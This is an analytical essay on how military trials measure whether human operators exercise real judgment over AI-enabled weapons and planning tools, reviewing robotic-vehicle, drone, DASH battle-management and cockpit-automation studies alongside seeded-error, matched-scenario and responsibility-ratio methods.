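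*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the Soldier Operational Experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight of the twelve soldiers were operators and gunners for four armed robotic vehicles, which they controlled from inside modified armoured vehicles. The other four crewed the armoured vehicles. The soldiers trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles before firing live rounds.

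Evaluators scored the four robot crews on seven firing tasks each, and a crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify on a task. The crews qualified on 23 of 28 attempts. Two crews qualified on all seven tasks and a third on six. The least experienced crew qualified on only three, because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

These are respectable scores for new equipment, but they measure little of the crews' judgment. Evaluators based them on how quickly crews engaged the targets, so a gunner who took a few more seconds to make sure of a target could lose points. Brewer and colleagues also report no targets that the crews were supposed to spare, so the results don't show how well crews could withhold fire.

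The soldiers' trust in the robots was low. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.86 for safety, while gunners rated them 3.50 and 3.67. Both groups rated autonomous capability lowest, at 1.43 for operators and 2.00 for gunners. In discussions after the runs, soldiers mentioned safety and reliability, and said little to suggest they were confident in the systems.

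The soldiers could shoot well while having little trust in the vehicles because they did many of the tasks by hand. The vehicles had technical faults, and for safety reasons their speed was limited in autonomous mode. The gunnery scores therefore reflect the soldiers' skill with manual controls at least as much as the quality of the autonomy. The soldiers' distrust may have been well calibrated, but this can't be checked because Brewer and colleagues give no figure for how reliable the autonomous functions were.

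The gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous driving poorly even though they hadn't used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the operators sitting with them. If so, ratings from the same crew are not independent, and a trial with eight people in four crews provides even less evidence than eight independent ratings would.

Another questionnaire, the "Situational Awareness Systems Trust" form, has a potentially misleading name. It measured soldiers' trust in equipment such as the 360-degree cameras, not their awareness of their surroundings. Average trust ranged from 26 to 52 out of 100 across roles. The standard deviations were above 30, so soldiers in the same role often disagreed widely.

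Brewer and colleagues also transcribed four gunnery runs and used software to count types of words. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", usually made up 6% to 8% of what crews said, compared with about 2.7% in ordinary language. In the run with the lowest score, they made up about 4%. The researchers think such words may indicate how well a team is working. Four runs are too few to establish this, and good performance could instead lead to more of these words, since a crew that is finding targets has more to say about what it sees.

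### From a table-top exercise to broken drones

In 2023, the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and machines interact. The Army's Armaments Center took on the weapons part of this work. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Armaments Center's work with 114 soldiers at six events.

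| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks without robots, then with the robots expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled and watched four types of drone, including live fire |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated lethal drone and armed quadruped (a four-legged robot) |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks |
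| Engineering event | 23 | Used a quadruped and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed quadruped (6) |

The sequence was sensible because the researchers could build the virtual environment from the terrain and scenarios of the table-top exercise, and from the mistakes that people and machines made there and in the mock battles. During the mock battles, eleven members of one platoon rated their trust in a lethal drone before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the larger company missions. Repeated ratings like these can show whether field experience changes opinions formed in the classroom.

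The live-fire event had the most useful design for studying calibration. The researchers assigned the 18 drone users to three groups, and the drone worked better for some groups than for others. If trust had followed performance, the groups' trust ratings should have differed. But the exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. The quadruped also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on trust. That is fair because soldiers will have to decide whether to rely on equipment that breaks, but the failures must have made the planned comparison harder to interpret.

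The researchers also began work on the Army's questionnaire for lethal autonomous systems, partly because they thought existing trust scales relied too much on civilians or young personnel with little experience of operations. With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, they wrote questions that compared the machine with a "battle buddy". The topics included providing covering fire, staying hidden, avoiding friendly casualties and carrying out kill orders without close supervision. Soldiers answered with ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false choices and short explanations.

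A factor analysis of the answers from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the engineering event produced four factors. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions were positive statements about trust but had negative loadings, meaning that soldiers who scored higher on the factor agreed with them less.

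Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They partly blame confusing questions, including some that covered two things at once. The sample may be another reason, since at most 67 soldiers took part in those three events, which is few for finding four factors, and they rated different machines in different settings. An odd factor could easily disappear or change with another group.

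Their paper describes the programme's methods and gives no trust scores. When they wrote it, they were still analysing the answers and many hours of body-camera and microphone recordings. They had also measured soldiers' performance and reliance in the virtual environment to learn how trust changes with the weapon's level of autonomy. Those data could be more useful than the questionnaire, because they record what soldiers did with the weapons as well as what they thought of them.

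### Faster plans from the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run larger events with software that plans operations but does not fire weapons. The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings companies' AI tools and military battle managers together in Las Vegas for about two weeks at a time. The tools propose courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, intelligence and suppression of air defences it would need.

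The Air Force held three of these events in 2025. In the first, average decision time fell by a factor of seven, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*. For the second, the Department of Defense reported that the software needed under ten seconds to recommend a course of action and came up with about 30 times as many options as people working without it. In one hour, tools from two of the companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems.

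That comes to about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review them all. In practice, she would have to let the software choose a shortlist and could apply her own judgment only to the options on it. The number of options generated therefore measures the software. To learn about the operator, the Air Force would have to report how many options she examined and why she chose the one she did.

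At the third event, in September, seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy vessel that needed protection, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Air Force's own results appear in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a release on the American military's media service:

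| | People working by traditional methods | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | Typically around 19 minutes | Up to 90% faster |
| Share that was viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

Taking 90% off 19 minutes leaves just under two minutes, which is a large gain in speed. The gain in quality may also be large, but the comparison is between the best tools and typical people. The average for all the tools could be well below 97%, and the best human planners were presumably well above 48%.

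If the best tool really produces viable plans 97% of the time, a battle manager who approves every plan without reading it will do far better than one who plans without help. To find out whether the manager is adding anything, a trial would need to count how many unsound plans she rejects, either among the other 3% or from a worse tool. The published results cover speed and the share of viable plans, but not that count. Operators probably had some errors to catch, because the title of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions hallucinations, which are false outputs that an AI system presents as fact.

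Frost told the Dayton Daily News that the tools weren't perfect but that participants would have loved to have them the next day. This is good evidence that battle managers found the tools useful, but weaker evidence that they could tell a good plan from a bad one, since people can be just as enthusiastic about software they have stopped checking.

More recent events have produced similar claims. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in MASH, a follow-on experiment held in May 2026, with analysis still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another DASH event, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. This time researchers collected workload data. Frost cited the data, without giving a figure, to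 support the view that the two services face the same decision-making problems. She also said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources.

### Workload, awareness and trust in one study

None of these trials reports standard measures of workload, situation awareness and trust together. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, reports all three, but it used a desktop simulation of cockpit work without weapons. The participants were 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours.

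The aviators watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks, all at the same time. When a model estimated that their workload was too high, automation could take over one of these tasks and return it when the workload fell. The researchers varied two features in a series of 10-minute sessions. Handoffs were either voluntary, where the software suggested a change and the aviator decided, or forced, where the software made the change itself. The display was either transparent, showing the workload estimate and the thresholds behind the software's decisions, or opaque, hiding both.

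Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, that voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness and trust, and that an opaque display with voluntary handoffs worked best. They advise designers to make that combination the default. But the averages in the same report are hard to reconcile with part of that conclusion. The figures below combine the voluntary and forced sessions.

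| Average score | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| TOAST understanding (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The researchers write in their summary that transparent displays made multitasking less efficient and that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection. The averages match the summary only on comprehension. With the transparent display, multitasking was more efficient and projection scores were more than twice as high. NASA-TLX scores hardly differed between the displays, so aviators didn't report the extra workload on that questionnaire. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it would be unwise to use this study to justify hiding information from operators.

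The evidence for voluntary handoffs is more consistent. Average SAGAT comprehension was about 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. Part of the difference may arise because one query was about which jobs had been automated in the previous round, which an aviator who had switched on the automation herself would easily remember. Even so, an operator should know which jobs the machine is doing, and the result suggests that she is more likely to know if she chose to automate them.

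Vogl and colleagues also tracked how long aviators looked at jobs that the automation was handling, and treated longer looks as a sign of lower trust. On average, aviators looked longer at all four automated jobs after forced handoffs than after voluntary ones, and the researchers describe the shorter looks as less "over-monitoring". But the automation was designed to be only about 80% reliable, so watching it may have been sensible. In a weapon trial, the same monitoring could prevent a wrongful engagement. Reliability also stayed the same in every session, so the study can't show whether trust would have fallen if the automation had become less reliable.

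### Which trials tested wrong recommendations?

Only the Tomahawk and F-16 experiments report how people performed when researchers deliberately gave them wrong recommendations, and neither reports separately how often people accepted the wrong ones. Soldiers and battle managers took part in the trials with real weapons and operational planning tools, but those trials have no published results of this kind.

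| Trial | Participants | Wrong recommendations on purpose? | Published evidence on detecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk retargeting | 64 students | Yes, for half of the students | More wrong answers when the advice was wrong |
| Uncrewed wingmen | 14 pilots and 14 others | Yes, 10 of the 20 each person received | Lower compliance and accuracy when most advice was wrong, with feedback after each decision |
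| Fort Carson gunnery | 12 soldiers | None reported | None; gunnery scores, trust ratings and crew speech |
| Armaments Center programme | 114 soldiers | None reported, though drone performance varied between groups | None; methods and a questionnaire under development |
| DASH, 2025 | American, Canadian and British operators | None reported | None; speed, number of options and share of viable plans |
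| Army aeromedical study | 24 aviators | No, but the automation was imperfect at a fixed rate | None; workload, awareness and trust |

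## Do the scores show that an operator exercised judgment?

No standard score for situation awareness, workload or trust can show that an operator exercised judgment. She can know the situation, have time to think and trust her software about as much as it deserves, yet approve its proposals without considering them. The scores are still useful because they provide evidence about some parts of the claim that she exercised judgment.

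### Four parts of the claim

Under the working definition, an operator exercises judgment only if her decision depends on her own assessment of the evidence and changes with it. To judge well, she needs the relevant information, enough time and mental capacity to consider it, and the power to refuse. She must then base her decision on the evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
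|---|---|---|
| She had the relevant information | Answers to SAGAT, SPAM or QUASA questions; the pages she opened | Whether she used it |
| She had time and capacity | NASA-TLX and Bedford ratings; seconds available for the decision | Whether she spent them on the evidence |
| She was able to refuse | Console design; orders; refusals that took effect | Whether she considered refusing |
| She decided on the evidence | Seeded errors; matched scenarios; debriefs | How she would decide in situations nobody tested |

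A trust score doesn't show whether an operator exercised judgment. An operator with very high trust may be less inclined to look at the evidence, so a high score is a reason to check whether she did. But she could also trust good software and still examine its proposals. An operator with low trust may reject the software's proposals without considering them because she dislikes it.

The three standard scores also don't measure whether an operator has the power to refuse a proposal. A console may fire unless she objects within five seconds, or she may be under orders to treat the software's label as authoritative. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. Testers can check for this fairly easily by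 having a crew refuse a proposal in rehearsal and confirming that the weapon doesn't fire. They can also ask operators what would happen to them if they refused a proposal that turned out to be right. An operator who expects a reprimand may feel that she has no choice, even if the console lets her refuse.

### Good scores without judgment, and judgment without good scores

Suppose testers freeze the simulation just before a decision about track 12, and an operator answers all six queries correctly. She knows that the track's label is old and that an airliner is close behind the aircraft. When the simulation resumes, a proposal to fire appears, and she approves it within a second, as she did the last thirty. Afterwards she reports moderate workload and a sensible level of trust. Her scores are all good, but she has fired on the aircraft despite knowing good reasons not to.

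In that case, the team would at least see a mistake in the log. If the label had been right, the same reflex would have produced a correct engagement, and neither the scores nor the outcome would have given the team a reason to look further.

Conversely, an expert can exercise judgment and still score poorly. She glances at track 12, sees that its climb doesn't fit an attack and refuses to fire. When the testers freeze the simulation a minute later, she has forgotten the altitude and the source of the label because she no longer needed them, and she scores two out of six. She would have fired if the aircraft had been descending towards the base, so by the working definition she exercised judgment, and she did so faster than a novice who could recite every detail.

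A team can reduce the expert's problem by freezing the simulation before rather than after the decision and asking only about facts relevant to it. Better queries won't help with the operator who approves by reflex, because they measure only what she knows.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors test whether decisions follow the evidence, but an operator can catch one only if the console gives her enough evidence. Before the trial, the team should show the scenario to a few experienced operators, without a time limit, and drop any error they can't find. Otherwise a missed error may reflect a poor display or an impossible problem.

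Even in a fair test, an operator can examine the evidence and misread it. A missed error is therefore weaker evidence against judgment than a caught error is for it, and the team should check the log to see whether she opened the relevant page. The number of seeded errors also matters. Missing all five doesn't show that an operator never checks, because one who catches 45% of errors in the long run would still miss five in a row about 5% of the time. An operator who catches 26% would miss ten in a row about as often.

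Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, gave people advice that was sometimes wrong and recorded their own decisions before they saw it. In two online experiments with 90 people each, participants commanded a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. They studied six charts of the proposed flight path, chose to execute or abort the landing, then saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision. In the first experiment, the computer was always right. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a condition that the researchers kept secret.

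Some participants also saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry before they saw the flight path. The researchers report that this information improved initial and final decisions and helped people work out when the computer was likely to be wrong. An air-defence team could similarly show crews the track's altitude, route and transponder signal a few seconds before the software's label.

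The participants were members of the public and had no time limit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained crews with eight seconds to decide. Recording a first answer also changes the operators' job, so a team could use the method in some runs to find out what operators can judge, and leave it out of others to find out what they normally do.

### Matched scenarios

Seeded errors test only what operators do with bad advice. In a matched pair of scenarios, the team keeps the recommendation the same and changes one fact. Suppose the software labels an aircraft hostile and proposes to fire in both versions. In one, the aircraft is descending towards the base without a transponder signal. In the other, everything is the same except that it's climbing away. An operator can respond to the pair in four ways:

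| Aircraft descending | Aircraft climbing away | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Holds | The flight path affected her decision |
| Fires | Fires | She followed the label, missed the change or thought it unimportant |
| Holds | Holds | She distrusts the label, or has a rule that requires more evidence |
| Holds | Fires | She misread the display or chose inconsistently |

This measure comes closest to the working definition because it tests whether a different fact leads to a different decision. It shows how the operator tends to decide in similar situations. It can't show what she would have decided in a particular engagement had the facts been different, since nobody can repeat the same moment with the same person in the same state of mind.

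One pair isn't enough to establish even that. An operator who fires at random half the time will produce the "fires, then holds" pattern in a quarter of pairs, but the chance that she will produce it in four pairs out of four is about 0.4%. The pairs should change different facts, because an operator might respond to the flight path every time but never consider the airliner.

The hardest practical problem is that the operator may recognise the second version. To make this less likely, testers can rotate the map, rename the tracks and put other scenarios in between. They could instead give each version to different crews, but this shows only whether the changed fact affected crews on average. If 11 of 12 crews fire in one version and 3 of 12 in the other, flight path clearly affected the group's decisions, though some crews might have fired in either version.

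An operator can also produce the right pattern by following a fixed rule. If she never fires on a climbing aircraft, for example, she would pass this pair without considering anything else. Testers can add a version in which the rule gives the wrong answer, such as an attacker that climbs briefly before releasing a weapon. If she gets that version right too, she is less likely to be following a simple rule.

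None of the published trials with armed systems described so far reports matched pairs like these, and the Tomahawk experiment compared different groups of students. A simulator team could build the pairs with little extra work, because it already controls the script.

### Asking operators why

In a debrief, the team plays back the engagement and asks the operator why she fired or held fire. She may give a reason no log could capture, such as a worry about the neighbouring unit's reports that day. Her answer can also explain an ambiguous result from a matched pair. For example, if she fired in both versions, she might say she noticed the climb but took it for an evasive turn.

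However, people can't recall their reasoning exactly, and may work out afterwards what a sensible person would have been thinking. An operator who approved by reflex can look at the replay, see that the aircraft was descending and sincerely give that as her reason. She is more likely to do this if she knows the outcome, so the debrief should come before anyone tells her what the aircraft was. The first question should be open, because "Did you consider the airliner?" suggests an answer.

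The team can then compare her account with what she did. If she says she checked the age of the identification but the log shows she never opened that page, she either misremembers or got the information elsewhere. The team can also ask what would have changed her mind. If she says a civilian transponder code would have stopped her, a later scenario can include one to test whether she does stop. An explanation that can be tested this way is much better evidence than one that is only plausible.

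### A ratio for the operator's share

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, instead measure how much of the operator's behaviour the machine's output does not determine, and call this her causal responsibility. The term refers to her contribution to the outcome, and a court deciding whether to blame her would need to know much more.

Their formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a set of possible actions x, each with probability p(x), the entropy is

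H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If an operator fires on half of all tracks and holds on the other half, the entropy of her actions is 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. If she always fires, it is 0, because there is nothing to guess. For a weapon in which the software classifies a target and a person decides whether to engage it, Douer and Meyer define responsibility as

responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

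Here X is the person's action and Y is the software's label. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once someone knows the label, and H(X,Y) is their joint entropy. The ratio is 0 if the label completely determines the action and 1 if the label has no effect on it.

Operators A, B and C from the earlier example each worked through 100 tracks labelled "engage" and 100 labelled "hold". Operator A fired on 90 of the "engage" tracks and 10 of the "hold" tracks. The four combinations of label and action have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which gives a joint entropy of about 1.47 bits. The labels and her actions each have an entropy of 1 bit, so her ratio is (1.47 − 1) ÷ 1, or about 0.47.

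| | Ratio | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A, who caught most errors | 0.47 | 96% |
| Operator B, who followed nearly every label | 0.14 | 90% |
| Operator C, who rejected labels at random | 0.47 | 82% |
| A hypothetical operator who is always right | 0.47 | 100% |
| A hypothetical operator who tosses a coin | 1.00 | 50% |
| A hypothetical operator who does the opposite of every label | 0.00 | 10% |

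A and C have the same ratio because the label predicts their actions equally well. The calculation doesn't include the truth about the tracks, so it can't distinguish sound corrections from random ones. The ratio measures only independence from the machine, so an operator who decided by coin toss would score as fully independent.

The ratio also depends heavily on how accurate the software is. If the labels were 99% right instead of 90%, an operator who judged every track perfectly would nearly always agree with them, and her ratio would drop from 0.47 to 0.08. A minimum ratio of, say, 0.3 would then fail her even though she made no mistakes. A low ratio is more useful as a warning that the team can't learn much about an operator from ordinary runs, because she and the software rarely disagree. The team will need seeded errors or matched scenarios to find out whether she is judging the tracks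 herself or following the labels.

### What the model predicts for an autonomous weapon

Douer and Meyer used the model to calculate how much an ideal operator would contribute to a weapon that finds and classifies targets. The operator and the software use different evidence, such as an image and an electronic signature, and each has a d′, which measures how well they can tell targets from other objects. The ideal operator knows how good the software is and combines its label with her own evidence as well as possible.

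In their example, her share drops below 20% once the software's d′ is more than twice hers, and is close to zero once it's more than three times hers. Her share is between 40% and 60% if the two are equally good, and between 60% and 80% if they are equally poor, since she has little reason to abandon her own view for a poor label. Her share can also rise if she and the software's designers disagree about how serious each kind of mistake is. If she considers hitting a civilian aircraft far worse than they did, she should rely on the software's label less, even when it's more accurate than her eyes.

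The calculation gave the same result for a weapon that needs the operator's approval and for one that fires unless she stops it, because she makes the final decision in both cases and the model leaves out how long she takes. Douer and Meyer list this as a limitation, and it's a serious one for weapons. If she needs ten seconds to decide but has only eight, the weapon that needs her approval won't fire, but the other one will.

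They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because the person may contribute very little. This is a persuasive argument against counting approvals, but a weaker one for leaving the person out. Someone who changes one decision in a hundred contributes little on average, but that change may prevent an attack on an airliner.

### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

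Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Students acted as quality inspectors and decided whether a rectangle came from a group of long, defective items or a group of shorter, intact ones. The lengths in the two groups overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed the software's classification. Each student did 100 trials with each of two systems, and the first 50 with each were mainly for learning.

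The first experiment had 60 students. The researchers gave half the students a d′ of 1 (poor) and half a d′ of 2.3 (good) by changing how much the two groups of rectangles overlapped. Every student worked with one poor and one good system. In the second experiment, 30 students with poor ability used two good systems, one of which had a much lower threshold for showing a red light. Afterwards the students rated statements about how much they had relied on the system, and the researchers converted the ratings into a 1-to-7 score for felt responsibility.

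| Student | System | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, but far readier to show red | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six averages, the calculated and observed shares had a correlation of 0.98. The model therefore put the conditions in roughly the right order, but a high correlation can occur even when some errors are large. When students had poor ability and a good system, their calculated share was 12%, but their observed share was almost four times as large.

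Those students would have done better by contributing less, since their d′ with the system was 2.0 and the system's d′ alone was 2.3. They had overestimated their own eyesight relative to the software, much like the students who underused accurate cues in the luggage-screening task. A manager looking for evidence of human involvement could be pleased with the 46% share, even though the involvement made the results worse.

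These students may well have exercised judgment by the working definition, since they kept using their own view of the rectangle. But some of their independence could have been inconsistency, and the ratio does not distinguish the two. To separate them, the researchers would have to check whether longer rectangles led to more rejections when the light was the same colour.

Felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed share across the six averages, which gives some support for asking operators how much they contributed. But the researchers' analysis suggests that students based their answers more on how good the system seemed than on their actual contribution. An operator who is impressed by her software may report a small contribution even if she corrected it several times.

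The students also rated whether another person using the same system "remains responsible for the classification process". Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers and found that they closely matched the students' ratings of themselves. On the original scale, however, students with poor ability and a good system rated their own contribution at 2.5 but another person's responsibility at 4.3. The second question uses the word "responsible", so some students may have been thinking of duty or blame. People can apparently hold someone responsible for decisions they believe a machine mostly made.

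### Judging a single engagement

An entropy-based ratio has to be calculated from many decisions, but an inquiry into a friendly-fire accident usually concerns one. Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore proposed two measures for a single event in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

One score measures the operator's share in forming the assessment on which she acted. An analyst estimates the chance that the aircraft was hostile from all the information she had, then from the software's information alone, and then from her own observations alone. Her share is 0 if the full estimate equals the one from the software's information, and 1 if it equals the one from her own observations. The calculation assumes that she combined all the information optimally, so it shows what she should have believed. It doesn't measure what she did believe or whether she thought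 about it at all.

The other measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) ÷ e^U(best action)

U is the expected value of an action, including the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose an analyst gives holding fire a value of 3 and firing a value of 1. Firing then has a reasonableness of e^(1−3), or about 0.14, while holding has a reasonableness of 1. With units half as large, the values would be 6 and 2, and the reasonableness of firing would drop to about 0.02. Holding is still the better action, but the reasonableness of firing depends on the choice of units. The values also depend on how bad the analyst thinks it is to hit an airliner.

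The reasonableness score could help an inquiry avoid blaming an operator for a sensible decision that ended badly. But it isn't evidence that the operator exercised judgment, because an operator who approves a sound proposal without looking at it also gets the maximum score of 1.

### Proposals to measure meaningful human control

Some researchers try to evaluate human control as a whole. At the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, build on six dimensions of control that Boardman and another colleague, Butcher, set out in earlier work for NATO. Each is a matter of degree:

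| Dimension of control | Part of the claim about judgment |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among the possible actions | Ability to refuse |
| Ability to affect the system's behaviour | Ability to refuse |
| Time to decide and intervene | Time and capacity |
| Understanding of the situation | Information |
| Understanding of the system | Information |
| Ability to predict what the system will do | Information |

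The right-hand column is an interpretation, but it shows that all six dimensions describe what a person is able to do, and that none covers whether she then bases her decision on the evidence. The NATO group's working description of control likewise refers to people having "the ability to make informed choices". A team could use the six dimensions as a checklist for the console and the orders, but would need other tests for the decisions.

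The list also separates understanding the situation from understanding the system. SAGAT queries usually cover the situation, so a team would have to add questions about the system.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, propose three measures for laboratory trials. The first is how much control people feel they have, which testers can assess with questionnaires and interviews. The second, "moral ability", is whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well and understand the moral consequences. The third is whether the team's behaviour matched the person's moral values. To assess this, the researchers suggest asking team members afterwards whether they found the decisions ethically appropriate.

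Eight soldiers in the Netherlands tried an early version. They wore virtual-reality equipment and walked on a treadmill while working with a simulated dog-shaped robot. In the scenario, teams searched for victims and gathered intelligence on possible attackers after an explosion in a block of flats. The robot carried no weapons, because the Dutch defence ministry doesn't plan to arm such robots.

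The soldiers felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They also had trouble making sure that a robot in view wasn't hostile. Several thought human control was important but didn't want approving many of the robot's actions to add to their workload. A week later, they returned for a workshop on the values at stake, such as civilians' privacy and the safety of their own troops.

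Van Diggelen and colleagues used these comments to write new design requirements, a reasonable use of eight people's opinions. They didn't publish scores for the three measures or test whether the soldiers' decisions followed the evidence, so the study can't show how well the measures work. It is also easy to mistake feeling in control for being in control. The students with poor eyesight and good software kept a large share of the decisions for themselves and got worse results.

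In January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a report on human control of military AI. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the report notes broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary and presents a model of how different methods of control interact. That agreement doesn't give a trial team a way to score human control.

### What low scores can rule out

Critics of approval as a safeguard argue that a person's signature on a machine's decision proves only that the person signed. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy, but they have too little time, understanding or power to affect the result. Such people can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. By this argument, an operator's approval of 100% of engagements doesn't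 show whether the operator had control, and good awareness and workload scores make the approvals look more meaningful than they are.

Testers can reply that their scores are better at showing that an operator did not exercise judgment. If judgment requires information, time and the power to refuse, evidence that one of them was missing can rule it out, though evidence that all three were present can't prove it. A programme that fails such a test needs a new design, even if it has many approvals on record.

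This reply is right in principle, but it applies to fewer low scores than testers might hope. The expert who scored two out of six on recall did exercise judgment. A high workload rating may come from an operator who checked everything. An operator who was wrong about every fact on the screen may still have weighed her false beliefs carefully, in which case she exercised judgment, though such badly informed judgment may be just as dangerous as none.

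The useful low results come from the log of a single engagement. An operator who fires without opening the only page that shows an identification's age, or hearing the age by radio, can't have taken it into account. If she approves a proposal 0.8 seconds after a new track appears, she almost certainly had no time to assess it. The same delay would be much weaker evidence if she had been watching the track for three minutes before the proposal came up. An average score for the whole run wouldn't support any of these conclusions.

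Averages are more helpful for judging the system. With the old display in the earlier SAGAT example, operators were wrong about the age of an identification in 15 of 24 freezes, which is good evidence that the display doesn't let them use that fact. This kind of evidence is directly relevant to Directive 3000.09, which concerns design. Good results for information, time and the power to refuse would support a claim that the design meets the directive, but they wouldn't support a claim that personnel actually exercise judgment, which the Senate's draft bill would require.

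### The commander's judgment before launch

All these tests focus on the person at the console, and some military researchers think that focus is wrong. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the idea of meaningful human control is inadequate in military settings and propose "meaningful human command" as a more workable standard. An earlier work with the same main title, *Meaningful human command* (2023), proposes advance control directives, which are decisions people make beforehand about what a weapon may do. These directives would provide a basis for moral and legal responsibility when the action is too fast for anyone to supervise.

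The practical case for this is strong. Boardman and McNeish point out that an enemy may jam communications, that defence against incoming missiles may require faster responses than a person can give, and that there may be more systems than people can watch. A commander who plans the day before has hours to consider the risk to civilians and can ask a lawyer, while the operator has eight seconds. If a policy requires careful human judgment, it seems sensible to look for it at the planning stage, when there is more time.

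The disadvantage of deciding in advance is that the commander knows less about the situation at the moment of attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe this trade-off and recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, then using real-time control for late adjustments. They compare three naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that someone made when launching it. An intelligent mine explodes when it detects a ship's sound signature that someone chose, perhaps long before. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more freedom to interpret its orders. There is no sharp boundary between the three, but the commander's judgment determines less of the outcome as the machine's freedom grows.

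A trial can test the commander's judgment with the same four parts. She needs to know how often the software mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker, and what traffic to expect in the area. She also needs time to plan and the authority to decline the mission. To find out whether she bases her decisions on the evidence, testers could give her matched planning problems, such as two operations that are identical except that a ferry crosses the area in one. If she sets the same boundaries and two-hour limit for both, the ferry probably played no part in her decision.

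The trial should also continue after the launch, because the facts behind a good plan can change. If the ferry changes its route an hour later, her original approval no longer fits the situation. Firlej and Taeihagh note that the 2012 version of the American directive called for a weapon to stop or seek further human input if it couldn't complete an engagement as its operators intended. Testers could introduce the ferry during the run and record whether the weapon stops and whether anyone with the authority to recall it notices in time.

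How much the commander's judgment can replace the operator's depends on how the force plans to use the weapon. For an interceptor confined to empty sea, the commander's judgment may replace nearly all of the operator's. But if the plan relies on an operator to tell airliners from bombers one at a time, careful planning by the commander can't make up for an operator who approves engagements by reflex. A trial team therefore has to establish beforehand who is supposed to make each decision, and test that person on it.

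## How far do trial results carry over to combat?

Even a good trial tests only a few people for a few days. Suppose an operator catches 16 of 20 seeded errors in a simulator. Her commander wants to know whether she will catch the one real error the software makes six months later, on a quiet night. Her score may be a poor guide, because conditions in service can change how she behaves. Twenty errors are also too few to measure her detection rate precisely, even in the simulator.

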